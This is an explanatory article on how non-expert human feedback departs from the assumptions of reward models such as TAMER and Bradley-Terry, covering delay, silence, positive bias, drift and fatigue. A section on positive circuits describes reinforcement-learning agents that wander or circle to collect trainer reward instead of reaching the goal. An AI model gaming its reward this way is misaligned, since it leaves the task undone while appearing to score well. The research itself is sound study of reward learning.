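# Noise, inconsistency and fatigue in non-expert trainers' feedback

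## What a reward model assumes about the person giving feedback

People with no training in machine learning can teach a computer agent by judging what it does. They press a key for good or bad, give a score, or pick the better of two attempts, and a learning algorithm turns those judgements into behaviour. The approach suits tasks whose goal is easy to recognise but hard to write as a formula, and it is now a standard step in training the language models behind chatbots. Any such algorithm needs a mathematical model of how a person's judgements relate to the quality of the behaviour. The usual models assume steadier feedback than people actually give. Real feedback comes late or not at all, differs from one person to the next, and changes as training goes on.

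### A session with two keys

In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) had undergraduates at the University of Texas at Austin watch a program play Tetris. Each student had one key for good and one for bad. While the program placed one piece, the student could judge the placement of the previous piece. Repeated presses made the judgement stronger, so a placement could earn any whole number from −4 to 4.

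The student here is a non-expert trainer, a person without machine-learning training whose feedback an agent learns from. The agent is the program, the state is the situation it faces (the board and the falling piece), an action is one of its options (a resting place for the piece), and the policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer also supplies a reward, a number for each action, such as one point per cleared line, and the agent searches for the policy that earns the most reward over time. The Tetris agent had no such formula, so it had to build a substitute from key presses. This substitute is a reward model, a function fitted to human feedback that scores behaviour the person has not judged.

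A key press is the simplest kind of evaluative feedback, a judgement of what the agent has just done. A rating is the same judgement on a finer scale. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, collected both from crowdworkers who watched a robot task, and in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) people chatted with language models and scored the answers. A preference label instead records which of two behaviours or answers a person chose as better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractors took an average of three to five seconds to compare each pair.

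### TAMER: key presses as examples of a function

The Tetris agent learned by a method called TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) assume that the trainer has in mind a function H(s, a) that assigns a number to every action a in every state s, and they treat each press as a sample of H. Learning H is then a supervised problem, like predicting house prices from past sales. The program gets inputs with answers attached and fits a function Ĥ that reproduces those answers and extends to new inputs.

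At each time step the agent adds up the feedback the trainer has entered since the last step. If the total h is not zero, the agent subtracts Ĥ's prediction from h and adjusts Ĥ's weights to reduce the error. For example, if Ĥ predicts +1 for a placement and the trainer gives +3, the error is 2, and with a step size of 0.01 each weight moves by 0.02 times the value of its feature. If h is zero, the weights stay the same, because a silent trainer may have stopped paying attention or may have quit, satisfied with the result. The agent then takes the action with the highest Ĥ, so Ĥ only has to rank the actions in the same order as H, even if its values differ.

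Trainers also press some time after the behaviour they are judging. This delay matters little in Tetris, which is slow, but in Mountain Car, where a simulated car rocks between two hills to gather speed, the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds. Knox and Stone divide the credit for each press among recent actions, in proportion to the probability that the trainer was judging each one. For Mountain Car, they assumed the delay was equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. A press at the very end of a time step then gives no credit to the latest action, a quarter to the one before it, and three eighths to each of the two before that.

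A TAMER agent picks the action it predicts will get the best feedback from the trainer. A conventional agent would maximise return, the sum of all future rewards, in which a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and TAMER in effect sets it to 0. The justification is that trainers already consider an action's later effects. A trainer who punishes a Tetris placement that leaves a hole is thinking of the trouble the hole will cause ten pieces later. Knox, Glass and colleagues therefore liken feedback to a noisy estimate of return, and an agent that added up such estimates would count the same future rewards many times.

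Summing feedback can also keep an agent from completing the task at all. For example, a trainer might teach a simulated robot to walk to a goal, where the episode ends, by giving +1 for each step towards the goal and −1 for only every second step away from it. A robot that steps forward and back for ever then gains half a point per lap on average, without limit, while a robot that reaches the goal receives no more reward. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this a positive circuit. They noticed that earlier projects had moved towards short-sighted agents without anyone remarking on it. Several used discount factors of 0.7 or 0.75, whereas agents with programmed rewards seldom use one below 0.9.

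*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that the user of a short-sighted agent has to work out which actions deserve credit and foresee long-term harm. A trainer who rewards only immediate results gives such an agent the wrong kind of feedback. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) reports that TAMER faltered on this kind of feedback in a simulated grid world.

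The notation H(s, a) has no term for time or for how well the agent has been playing. Knox and Stone conjectured from the start, in 2009, but did not test, that H changes because trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. They chose a learning rule that could follow a changing function. The rule still treats an early press and a late one as samples of one function, but gives the late one more influence.

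### Bradley-Terry: choices as differences in score

Preference labels need another link between judgement and score. The usual one is a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two behaviours, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

If r(A) = 3 and r(B) = 2, the gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose A about 73 times in 100. A gap of 2 gives 88 and a gap of 3 gives 95, while equal scores give 50. Fitting a reward model means searching for the scores that would have made the recorded choices most probable. Christiano and colleagues did this with the predicted rewards summed over each clip. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) says that for chatbots, developers often take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer with one that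 outputs a single number.

Predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, which is why Christiano and colleagues shift their learned rewards to an average of zero before using them. Doubling every score does change predictions, raising a 73% chance that someone picks the higher-scoring behaviour to 88%. One unit of r therefore has a definite meaning in terms of people's choices, as the difference at which they pick the higher-scoring behaviour with odds of about 2.7 to 1. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other.

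The unit therefore mixes how much two behaviours differ with how reliably people act on the difference. A common extension separates the two by adding a reliability parameter β, so that P = σ(β(r(A) − r(B))). A careful person with β = 1 comparing behaviours one unit apart will choose the better one 73% of the time. So will a careless person with β = 0.5 comparing behaviours two units apart, and a researcher cannot tell these cases apart from the labels alone. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley-Terry as the special case in which the noise follows a logistic distribution with a scale of one, which amounts to fixing β in advance.

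Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows that this is harmless as long as β is the same for every comparison, because the scores are only rescaled. It stops being harmless when some differences are harder to see than others. An even split between two answers may mean that they are equally good, or that one contains a serious error in fluent prose that half the readers missed.

How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model can work well if it ranks answers correctly, even if its probabilities are wrong. A correct ranking is enough to pick the best of several answers, but training a policy against the scores depends on their size as well as their order. In the standard objective for language models, which Liu and colleagues set out, a penalty of weight τ keeps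 the new policy close to the old one, and doubling every score has the same effect as halving τ.

### Five assumptions

TAMER and Bradley-Terry take different inputs but rest on nearly the same picture of the person.

1. Feedback arrives. TAMER learns nothing from silence, and a preference data set contains only the pairs that somebody answered. The ideal case is an oracle, a supervisor who answers every query at once and without error. Christiano and colleagues programmed one as a benchmark for their contractors; people, as workload studies confirm, are not oracles.

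2. Feedback refers to the behaviour that the algorithm credits with it. TAMER's delay window supposes that each press has one action as its target. Knox and Stone concede that this will sometimes be false, and Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, note that a person may mean a single moment or a whole sequence.

3. Feedback follows one unchanging standard. Neither H nor r has a place for the date, the trainer's mood or the agent's current skill. This is the assumption of a stationary supervisor, whose feedback on the same behaviour follows the same probabilities throughout training.

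4. Errors have a known form. Under Bradley-Terry, people err often when two behaviours are close and almost never when they are far apart. That describes a calibrated supervisor, one whose choice frequencies track the size of real differences in quality as the model assumes. Christiano and colleagues already found the form too generous and supposed in addition that a person answers at random 10% of the time. On an obvious pair, half of those random answers come out wrong, so no gap in score, however large, can push the predicted agreement above 95%.

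5. Feedback from different people can go into one pool. The standard model has a single r for everybody, although, as Liu and colleagues observe, annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency.

If feedback violates any of these assumptions, training may require only some extra labels, or the reward model may learn the wrong ranking.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) object that reward modelling presupposes that the person has a preference to report. They cite survey research from the 1960s in which people asked the same political question months apart gave close to random answers. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) makes a similar case from experiments in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that reward modelling is reasonable when raters share an understanding of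 the criterion, hold stable views and answer a well-designed question. They think many comparisons with a clear difference in quality meet those conditions. They worry about judgements of harm, neutrality or tone, and that worry seems justified.

### Error, bias, drift, fatigue and disagreement

Two conflicting labels on the same behaviour look alike in a data set whatever produced them. The causes are quite different.

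A student who means to press the good key but hits the bad one has made a random error. Such errors don't favor either label, so their effect averages out with more labels. The usual measure of random error is the flip rate, the probability that a recorded label is the opposite of the one the person's own standard implies.

A rater with a constant bias might score the longer answer higher every time, whatever it contains. Such a rater can be perfectly consistent, and collecting more of their labels only reinforces the mistake. Another example is positive bias, a tendency to give more reward than the agent's behaviour warrants, which matters a good deal for agents trained by key press.

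Drift is a change over time in how a person judges the same behaviour. For example, a trainer might press "good" for a placement in the first game and "bad" for the same placement in the fifth. One likely cause is policy-dependent feedback, in which the trainer judges an action against how well the agent currently behaves. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this dependence among the basic properties of human feedback. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that such feedback is mathematically different from a reward because it measures an advantage over current behaviour.

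Fatigue is a fall in the amount or care of feedback caused by time on the task. For example, after an hour of clips, a contractor might start choosing the left one without watching to the end. Fatigue that alters judgements also produces drift. A drop in the number of presses is weak evidence of fatigue, because trainers may stop for other reasons. Most of Knox and Stone's Tetris trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth game because, they said, they did not think they could make the agent any better.

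Two raters have a real difference of opinion when one wants a short answer, the other wants a full explanation, and each would choose the same way tomorrow. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish this from a difference in how raters read the question. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, the remedy is a better instruction rather than a personalised reward model.

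Distinguishing random error, constant bias, drift and fatigue requires more than one pass of labelling. Asking a trainer the same question twice within a few minutes measures self-agreement, which random error lowers and constant bias does not affect. With a longer gap between the questions, drift and fatigue can also lower it. Agreement between trainers reflects all of these as well as differences of opinion. A bias that every trainer shares can be detected only by comparing their feedback with an outside standard, such as the game's score.

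### Who the trainers are

Non-expert trainers have little in common beyond their lack of expertise. Many are students, like the Austin undergraduates. For *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues recruited 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, to train an agent in a version of the Super Mario game. Christiano and colleagues' contractors read one or two sentences about a task and then compared hundreds or thousands of clips. The 1,500 chatbot users in PRISM were also crowdworkers, from 75 countries according to the follow-up study *PRISM-X* (2026). A child with an audience and a paid contractor with a quota have different reasons to press a key, so a finding about one group may not apply to another.

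The label "non-expert" can be loose. In the 2009 TAMER experiments, fifteen of the nineteen Mountain Car trainers had a background in computer science. The other four did as well or slightly better, which is encouraging, but four people is a small sample.

Researchers have checked the five assumptions against such trainers in several ways. Live training experiments record feedback as it happens, but the same behaviour seldom recurs under the same conditions. Repeat-rating experiments deliberately show people the same behaviour again, and workload studies measure how demanding answering is. Records from a deployed agent and from large annotation projects cover more people over longer periods, but without experimental control. Simulations replace live trainers with a simulated trainer, a program that produces feedback from a known reward or policy, so every error is visible. Theoretical work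 derives how a given kind of error affects the learned scores. Trials of corrective methods test whether allowing for unreliable people helps.

Most of the human experiments date from 2001 to 2024 and used simple agents. For example, the Tetris player of 2012 chose its moves with a weighted sum of 46 features. The reward models of 2026 are far larger, but they still usually relate their scores to a person's choice with the Bradley-Terry formula of 1952.

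## Live training experiments: delay, silence and positive bias

When a person trains an agent live, researchers can log every action and judgement with its time. These logs show that trainers often respond to something other than the agent's latest action. Some feedback is about an action the agent has yet to take, and some arrives several actions late. Trainers also give feedback by staying silent.

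### Teaching a robot to bake

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie's kitchen held flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. The robot could turn left or right, pick an object up, put it down, or use one object on another. To finish, it had to mix the ingredients in the bowl, move the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. Certain mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, brought a reward of −1 and sent Sophie back to the start.

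Participants dragged the mouse up or down to send Sophie a more positive or more negative reward, on a scale from −1 to 1, while Sophie kept acting. They could make a reward about a particular object by clicking on it first. According to the instructions, participants could give Sophie feedback but could not tell her what to do. They earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone after training, and all but one taught her the task.

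Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard method that stores a number Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s, as an estimate of the discounted reward that will follow. After each action the program made this change:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.3 × [r + 0.75 × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state. A reward therefore changes the value of the action Sophie has just taken. The program ignored which object the participant had clicked.

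Many participants clicked on an object to say what Sophie should use next. Eight of the 18 sent fewer than half of their object messages about the last object Sophie had used. In the clearest cases, 15 of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie stood facing it. Both objects started out there, so Sophie had done nothing to earn the reward, and participants could only have meant "pick this up".

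For example, suppose all values are still zero and Sophie has just put the eggs back on the shelf. A participant who wants Sophie to take the bowl clicks on it and sends +1. The program raises the value of putting the eggs down from 0 to 0.3, and the value of picking up the bowl stays at 0. Sophie is more likely to put the eggs back next time.

The interface probably encouraged this. Clicking on an object is a natural way to point, so the figure of 15 in 18 may not apply to an interface with just two keys. Some participants also said in interviews that they had never understood what the object messages did. The participants were not all non-experts either, as they rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average.

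The other main finding was a preference for positive reward. On average, 69.8% of a participant's rewards were positive, and positive rewards became more frequent as training went on. This percentage alone does not establish a positive bias, because a robot that is getting better deserves more praise. But Knox and Stone note that 16 of the 18 participants gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was usually at its worst. They also found that of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris or drive the Mountain Car, 45 gave more reward than punishment in total and one gave equal amounts. Those who gave more reward included the trainers of eight Tetris agents that could not clear ten lines a game.

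Thomaz and colleagues suggest two reasons for the positive bias. People may have been encouraging Sophie as they would a pupil, and several said they expected it to learn better from positive feedback. They may also have given up on punishment because it had no visible effect. When a Q-learning agent receives −1, it lowers a value in a table and continues with its next action. The researchers planned to make Sophie undo its last action after a punishment when possible, for example by putting down an object it had just picked up.

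This was one of three changes that Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) had proposed for Sophie. The others were a separate channel for guidance and behaviour that shows the trainer what the agent is about to do or has learned. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), which shares the title *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* with the 18-person study, reports a second user study with guidance added. Learning improved significantly on several measures, which suggests that the rewards for empty bowls were not accidental clicks, since a guidance channel would have done little to reduce those. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) reports that in earlier work, people with a separate button for motivating the agent put less encouragement into their evaluations, and the agent learned better as a result.

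### Feedback that lands several actions late

Trainers give guidance before the action it concerns and ordinary feedback after it. A fast agent will have acted several more times before the trainer's key press for feedback registers.

TAMER therefore spreads the credit for each press over recent actions, according to an assumed distribution of delays. For their 2014 experiments, Knox and Stone assumed that all delays between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds were equally likely.

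Suppose an agent acts every 0.1 seconds and the trainer presses +1 just as the tenth action ends.

- The tenth action took place in the last 0.1 seconds, which is too recent, so it gets nothing.
- The ninth took place between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds ago. Half of it lies in the window, so it gets 0.05/0.25 = 0.2.
- The eighth and seventh lie wholly in the window and get 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 each.

If the trainer presses −1 one action later, the same rule gives −0.2 to the tenth action and −0.4 each to the ninth and eighth. The totals are now −0.2 for the tenth, −0.2 for the ninth, 0 for the eighth and +0.4 for the seventh. The two judgements cancel out on the eighth action, although the trainer may have had a definite opinion of it.

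The method's accuracy depends on how well the assumed window matches the trainer's actual delay. A trainer who takes 0.55 seconds to respond was judging the fifth action, but the method divides the credit among the seventh to ninth and gives the fifth none. More feedback from the same person does not help, because the person is late every time. The problem is smaller with slower agents. The robot in Knox and Stone's grid world moved about every 0.8 seconds, so if the same trainer gives feedback 0.55 seconds into a move, the entire window lies inside that move.

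Peng, Loftin and colleagues (2015), in *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, varied an agent's speed. Thirty online workers taught a virtual dog to follow commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room", and the dog took large or small steps at short or long intervals. With small, rapid steps it learned 77.8% of the tasks, compared with 91% to 93% under the other conditions. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), so the effect is uncertain. The researchers suspect that people often punished twice in quick succession. The first punishment made the dog plan a new move, and the second arrived before it had made that move, so the dog may have continued with the old one.

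### What silence means

Under the original TAMER rule, the reward model does not change when the trainer is silent. In the grid-world experiments, Knox and Stone used a version that updates at every step, so silence pulls the model's prediction towards zero. Neither rule depends on why the trainer was silent.

Treating a trainer's silence as a reward of zero gives the agent an ambiguous signal. Loftin, Peng and colleagues point out in *Learning Something from Nothing* (2014) that zero is better than −1, which suggests that the agent should carry on, but worse than +1, which suggests that it should try something else. Many dog trainers reward success with a treat and ignore failure, so their silence means "wrong", whereas silence from an owner who only ever scolds means "right".

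Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, looked for these habits in people training a virtual dog. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one of twelve points around the edge of a field, and the dog ran towards one of the four sides. The trainer could reward it, punish it or do nothing. The researchers sorted training sessions into four strategies by whether the trainer gave explicit feedback on more than half of the right actions, and whether they did so on more than half of the wrong ones. Peng and colleagues used almost the same scheme in their coloured-rooms experiment.

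| Strategy | Usual response to a right action | Usual response to a wrong action | Silence suggests | Rat task, volunteers | Rat task, online workers | Coloured rooms, online workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | reward | punishment | little | 93 | 446 | 5 |
| Reward-focused | reward | silence | wrong | 125 | 59 | 11 |
| Punishment-focused | silence | punishment | right | 6 | 4 | 42 |
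| Inactive | silence | silence | little | 3 | 10 | 249 |

Some of the volunteers came from internet groups for dog trainers, which helps explain why more than half of the volunteers' sessions were reward-focused. In one of the two volunteer studies, people with more dog-training experience were significantly more likely to focus on rewards. The online workers had no such background as a group, and 86% of their sessions were balanced. Replacing the dog with a robot made no significant difference to how they trained.

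The task mattered far more. In the coloured rooms, where a command took many steps, 81% of sessions were inactive. Peng and colleagues explain that the dog often behaved correctly without any feedback, so people left it alone and intervened, if at all, when it went wrong. Trainers still taught the dog 90% of the tasks. A designer who had tested only the rat task would have built a system that misinterpreted silence in the coloured rooms.

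Loftin and colleagues' learning method, Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning or SABL, makes the reading explicit. It supposes that the trainer first decides whether an action was right, and gets this wrong with probability ε. The trainer then stays silent with probability μ₊ after an action that seemed right, and μ₋ after one that seemed wrong. Hence

P(silence | right) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

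A reward-focused trainer with μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05 stays silent with probability 0.14 after a right action and 0.86 after a wrong one. At first, each of the dog's four directions has a 25% probability of being right for a given rat. If the dog runs left and the trainer says nothing, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that left is right to (0.25 × 0.14)/(0.25 × 0.14 + 0.75 × 0.86), or about 5%, and raises the other three directions to about 32% each. If the trainer is punishment-focused, with μ₊ and μ₋ swapped, the same silence raises left from 25% to 67%. Silence from a balanced trainer, for whom μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, leaves all four directions at 25%.

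SABL needs to know the strategy in advance. An extension, I-SABL, infers it from the history of the session. Once explicit feedback has shown which direction is right for some of the rats, the program can see whether this trainer tends to go quiet after right actions or after wrong ones, and can then interpret silence about the other rats. For each rat position it picks the direction with the highest value of

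α(n₊ − n₋) + βn₀

where n₊, n₋ and n₀ count the rewards, punishments and silences that have followed that direction. The weight α is positive. The weight β averages the logarithm of P(silence | right)/P(silence | wrong) over all possible strategies, giving more weight to those that explain the history well. It is positive if silence seems to mean approval and negative if it seems to mean disapproval. Since the best strategy depends on the guessed policy and the best policy on the guessed strategy, the program starts with a random policy and alternates between the two until the policy stops changing.

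Loftin and colleagues compared SABL and I-SABL with volunteer trainers. Their version of SABL assumed a balanced trainer, so it ignored silence. I-SABL learned the right response to all twelve rat positions in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL. Only 26 of the 43 volunteers finished training at least one dog, and many of them had experience with real dogs, so this was a favourable group for a method that learns from silence.

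An earlier comparison set the same SABL against two programs that average feedback as numbers. One ignored silence, as TAMER does, and the other counted it as zero. SABL learned all twelve responses in 53% of sessions, while the other two programs did so in 17% and 19%. Its advantage seems to have come from treating a press as evidence that an action is right or wrong, instead of as an amount of reward. It cannot have come from learning from silence, because SABL ignored silence too.

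Misreading a trainer's silence harms learning more than ignoring it does. In a larger grid world, a simulated reward-focused trainer taught I-SABL the task in about 69 steps on average. SABL needed 153 steps when it ignored silence, and it failed to learn in most runs when it treated silence as approval.

Outright errors were rarer than silences. Loftin and colleagues estimate that the volunteers in the rat task misjudged 8.5% of the actions on which they gave explicit feedback, and that one group of online workers misjudged 3.4%. These flip rates, measured against the task's rules, are not far from the 5% of wrong answers on obvious pairs that Christiano and colleagues built into their model of preference labels. One trainer reported hitting the wrong buttons at first. Another said that their timing was off, so some of these errors were delays.

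Cederborg and colleagues tried telling people what their silence would mean. In their experiment, 26 volunteers watched videos of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Pac-Man paused after each move to give them time to respond, yet they were silent about 30% of the time. After a first round without instructions about silence, the researchers told half the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence as approval and the other half that it would take it as disapproval. Both groups then judged mirror images of the same videos, so the moves were equivalent. A Q-learning agent used each set of judgements as advice about which action to choose, and the researchers recorded its average score over 1,000 games.

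| Source of advice | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| People without instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means disapproval | 459 | 410 |
| People told that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
| Program that knows one winning policy | 444 | 372 |

Telling people that silence would count as approval made their feedback clearly less useful. Those instructions also asked them to press "correct" only when they were sure that Pac-Man had made the best move, which may have deprived the agent of many helpful approvals. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because the other group was just as far into the session and did about as well as before. People, who could recognise several good ways to play, also did better than the program, which marked down any move that differed from its own winning policy.

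The researchers then varied how the agent interpreted silence. Treating it as approval gave the best results, even with feedback from the people who had been told that it meant disapproval. This may be because most of the moves in the videos deserved approval, so the result does not establish that people meant approval when they were silent. The moves were better than random, and an agent that treated all of them as good learned more than one that treated all of them as bad.

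### Why praise can keep an agent from finishing

Positive bias does little harm to a TAMER agent, which only needs to rank actions correctly, but it can severely harm an agent that adds up reward until the task ends.

Suppose a trainer gives +1 on 70% of steps and −1 on the other 30%, wherever the agent goes. The average step earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so wandering for 50 steps earns 20, while walking straight to a goal five steps away earns 2. If the trainer instead gave +1 for every step of the direct route, that route would earn 5. A bonus of 10 at the goal would raise the total to 15, but the agent could still earn more by wandering for 38 steps.

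Discounting changes the comparison. The next table compares endless wandering at 0.4 a step, which is worth 0.4/(1 − γ), with the direct route at +1 a step and no bonus.

| Discount factor γ | Endless wandering | Direct route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 0.99 | 40 | 4.9 |
| 1 | unlimited | 5 |

Knox and Stone found much the same pattern with real trainers. They had new agents maximise the reward predicted by models of 19 Mountain Car trainers' feedback, using different discount factors. All 19 models produced the worst possible performance with γ = 1, and 18 did with γ = 0.99. Yet the agents that never reached the goal collected more predicted reward than those that did. The five unsuccessful agents that the researchers watched were all going round in circles.

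Those trainers had been teaching short-sighted agents and might have behaved differently with far-sighted ones. To check, Knox and Stone recruited online workers to teach a robot to find water in a grid world of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Each worker trained an agent with one of five discount factors from 0 to 1. Success again fell as the discount factor rose. Of the 42 reward models, 35 contained at least one positive circuit, a loop that earns reward on every lap.

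The trainers adapted to γ. With γ = 0, all of them gave more reward than punishment, while with γ at 0.99 or above, most gave more punishment. One person who trained an agent with γ = 0.9 said that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. But even among the trainers who mostly punished, half left a positive circuit somewhere in the grid. To remove every positive circuit, a trainer has to track running totals along routes that the robot may never have taken.

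A designer could subtract a constant from every reward so that all rewards are negative and the agent learns to finish quickly. Knox and Stone reject this because it works only if every ending is a good one. If the grid had a pit closer to the start than the water is, the agent would head for the pit to end the episode sooner.

They recommend one of two remedies. The agent can be short-sighted, but then the trainer must approve each step. Or the designer can make the task continue by returning the robot to the start when it reaches the goal and letting it count the reward it earns afterwards. In the example above, a robot that keeps taking the five-step route at +1 a step then earns 50 in 50 steps, compared with 20 for wandering. A constant bonus on every step no longer favours either behaviour.

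When Knox and Stone repeated the grid-world experiment with a continuing task, agents did about equally well at every discount factor (γ) below 1. Far-sighted agents, those with a high γ, had also learned more about the task itself. When the researchers blocked the best route for agents that had learned to reach the water, nine of the 19 with γ = 0.99 found another way, compared with one of the 14 with γ = 0.9 and none with a lower γ.

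But this remedy relied on a grid small enough for the program to update every cell's value about 40 times per move. In larger tasks, programs usually concentrate on states near the agent. When Knox and Stone tried that, the median agent took 250 steps to first reach the water, up from 70. They again suspect positive bias. Unvisited cells start with a value of zero, so a little praise raises the value of visited cells above that of unvisited ones, and the agent stays close to where it has already been. They therefore still recommend short-sighted learning for practical use.

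Preference labels don't fully avoid the problem. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences in score, so comparisons of equally long clips cannot determine whether every step should carry a constant bonus. In a task that the agent can end, that bonus may affect whether it finishes or wanders.

### Reward as payment or as a message

Standard reinforcement learning treats reward as a quantity the learner tries to maximise. Psychologists have also considered that reward and punishment may be messages, which the teacher expects the learner to interpret. For example, a mother who says "good" at each step her child takes towards the door would be surprised if the child walked in circles to hear it again.

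The experiments fit the second account better. A trainer who meant reward as payment would avoid giving it for loops, but most of Knox and Stone's trainers left at least one rewarded loop. A reward for an empty bowl is clear as a hint but makes no sense as payment for work done. I-SABL could also use information from trainers' silence. The payment account does explain why trainers of far-sighted robots turned to punishment, but the second account could explain it too, because people change how they communicate when a message has no effect.

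In these settings, an algorithm probably loses more from a wrong assumption about what feedback refers to than from trainers' accidental errors. Outright errors affected 3% to 9% of explicit judgements in the rat task. Silence made up 30% of responses in Pac-Man and was the usual response in the coloured rooms, and most of Sophie's trainers rewarded at least one action that had not happened yet. The comparison is rough, because the percentages come from different tasks and cannot be added together, and no experiment here directly measured how much apparent noise was meaningful feedback that the algorithm mishandled.

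Unlike slips, such misreadings do not average out with more data. The comparison between SABL and I-SABL comes closest to a direct test. Changing the interpretation of silence roughly doubled the share of sessions in which the dog learned everything, but in half of the I-SABL sessions the trainer still stopped before the dog had done so.

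## Experiments on how feedback changes during training

Trainers rarely give feedback at the same rate throughout a session. A falling rate may be a sign of fatigue. Trainers may also be judging the agent against its current skill, so that a competent move no longer earns praise, or they may have learned that they can teach with less feedback. Designers need to know the cause because a break would help only if trainers are tired. Trainers who have raised their standards are still giving good information, but an algorithm that assumes a fixed standard will misread it.

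### Falling and rising rates

At the Amsterdam science museum, visitors trained Mario for up to 15 minutes. Li and colleagues excluded 63 of the 561 participants, many of whom had misunderstood the task or pressed keys at random. For the rest, they counted how many of every 200 time steps received feedback. The number rose at first and then fell steeply in all four conditions. Some trainers could see a leaderboard with the scores of the relatives or friends training beside them. *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* (Li, Hung and Whiteson, 2015), an earlier report on the same experiment, found that the leaderboard slightly raised the total amount of feedback (p = 0.05, effect size r = 0.10). Because both papers describe the same group of visitors, they count as only one piece of evidence for a decline.

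Li and colleagues say that trainers in earlier TAMER studies also gave a lot of feedback at first and very little later, and suggest that people tire of pressing keys. They also noticed that trainers changed what they were teaching. Running to the right was easy to teach and earned 100 points for finishing the level. Once Mario could do it, trainers moved on to harder lessons, such as picking up mushrooms, which earned no points. Mario then had to unlearn some of his running, and his scores fell. A trainer who rewards running early on and punishes it later may therefore be teaching a new lesson rather than being tired or inconsistent.

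By contrast, Thomaz and colleagues found that the ratio of rewards to actions for Sophie, the cake-baking robot, rose over the first three quarters of training and averaged 0.77. This may be because participants' pay depended on the result, which gave them a reason to keep going until the end.

The wording of the instructions also affects how often trainers give feedback. In one experiment with the Tetris agent, Knox and colleagues told students to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move. In a second, students were told to press a key if they felt it necessary to reward or punish the agent. Students in nearly identical conditions gave less feedback with the second wording. The amount of feedback is therefore a poor measure of how tired trainers are, unless the task and instructions stay the same.

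### Could the trainers have gone on?

One way to test for fatigue is to see whether trainers who would normally stop can be persuaded to continue. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues (2013) let 51 people train a Tetris agent online as often as they liked for a week. One group saw only the game. Another also saw a bar chart of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game so far. A third saw a chart of the agent's uncertainty about each placement, which was high when the board was unlike any the trainer had already given feedback on. The learning algorithm was the same for all three groups.

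| What trainers saw | People | Time spent | Steps trained | Key presses | Lines per game after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game only | 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 927 |
| Game and past scores | 16 | 3.2 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 1,242 |
| Game and uncertainty | 19 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 645 |

The three middle columns give averages as multiples of the first group's. Everyone in that group had stopped training by step 2,800, while the longest training in the study ran to about 20,000 steps. Since Li and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, most of the first group could presumably have continued for much longer. They probably stopped because they had lost interest or, like most of Knox and Stone's Tetris trainers, had decided they could not improve the agent any further.

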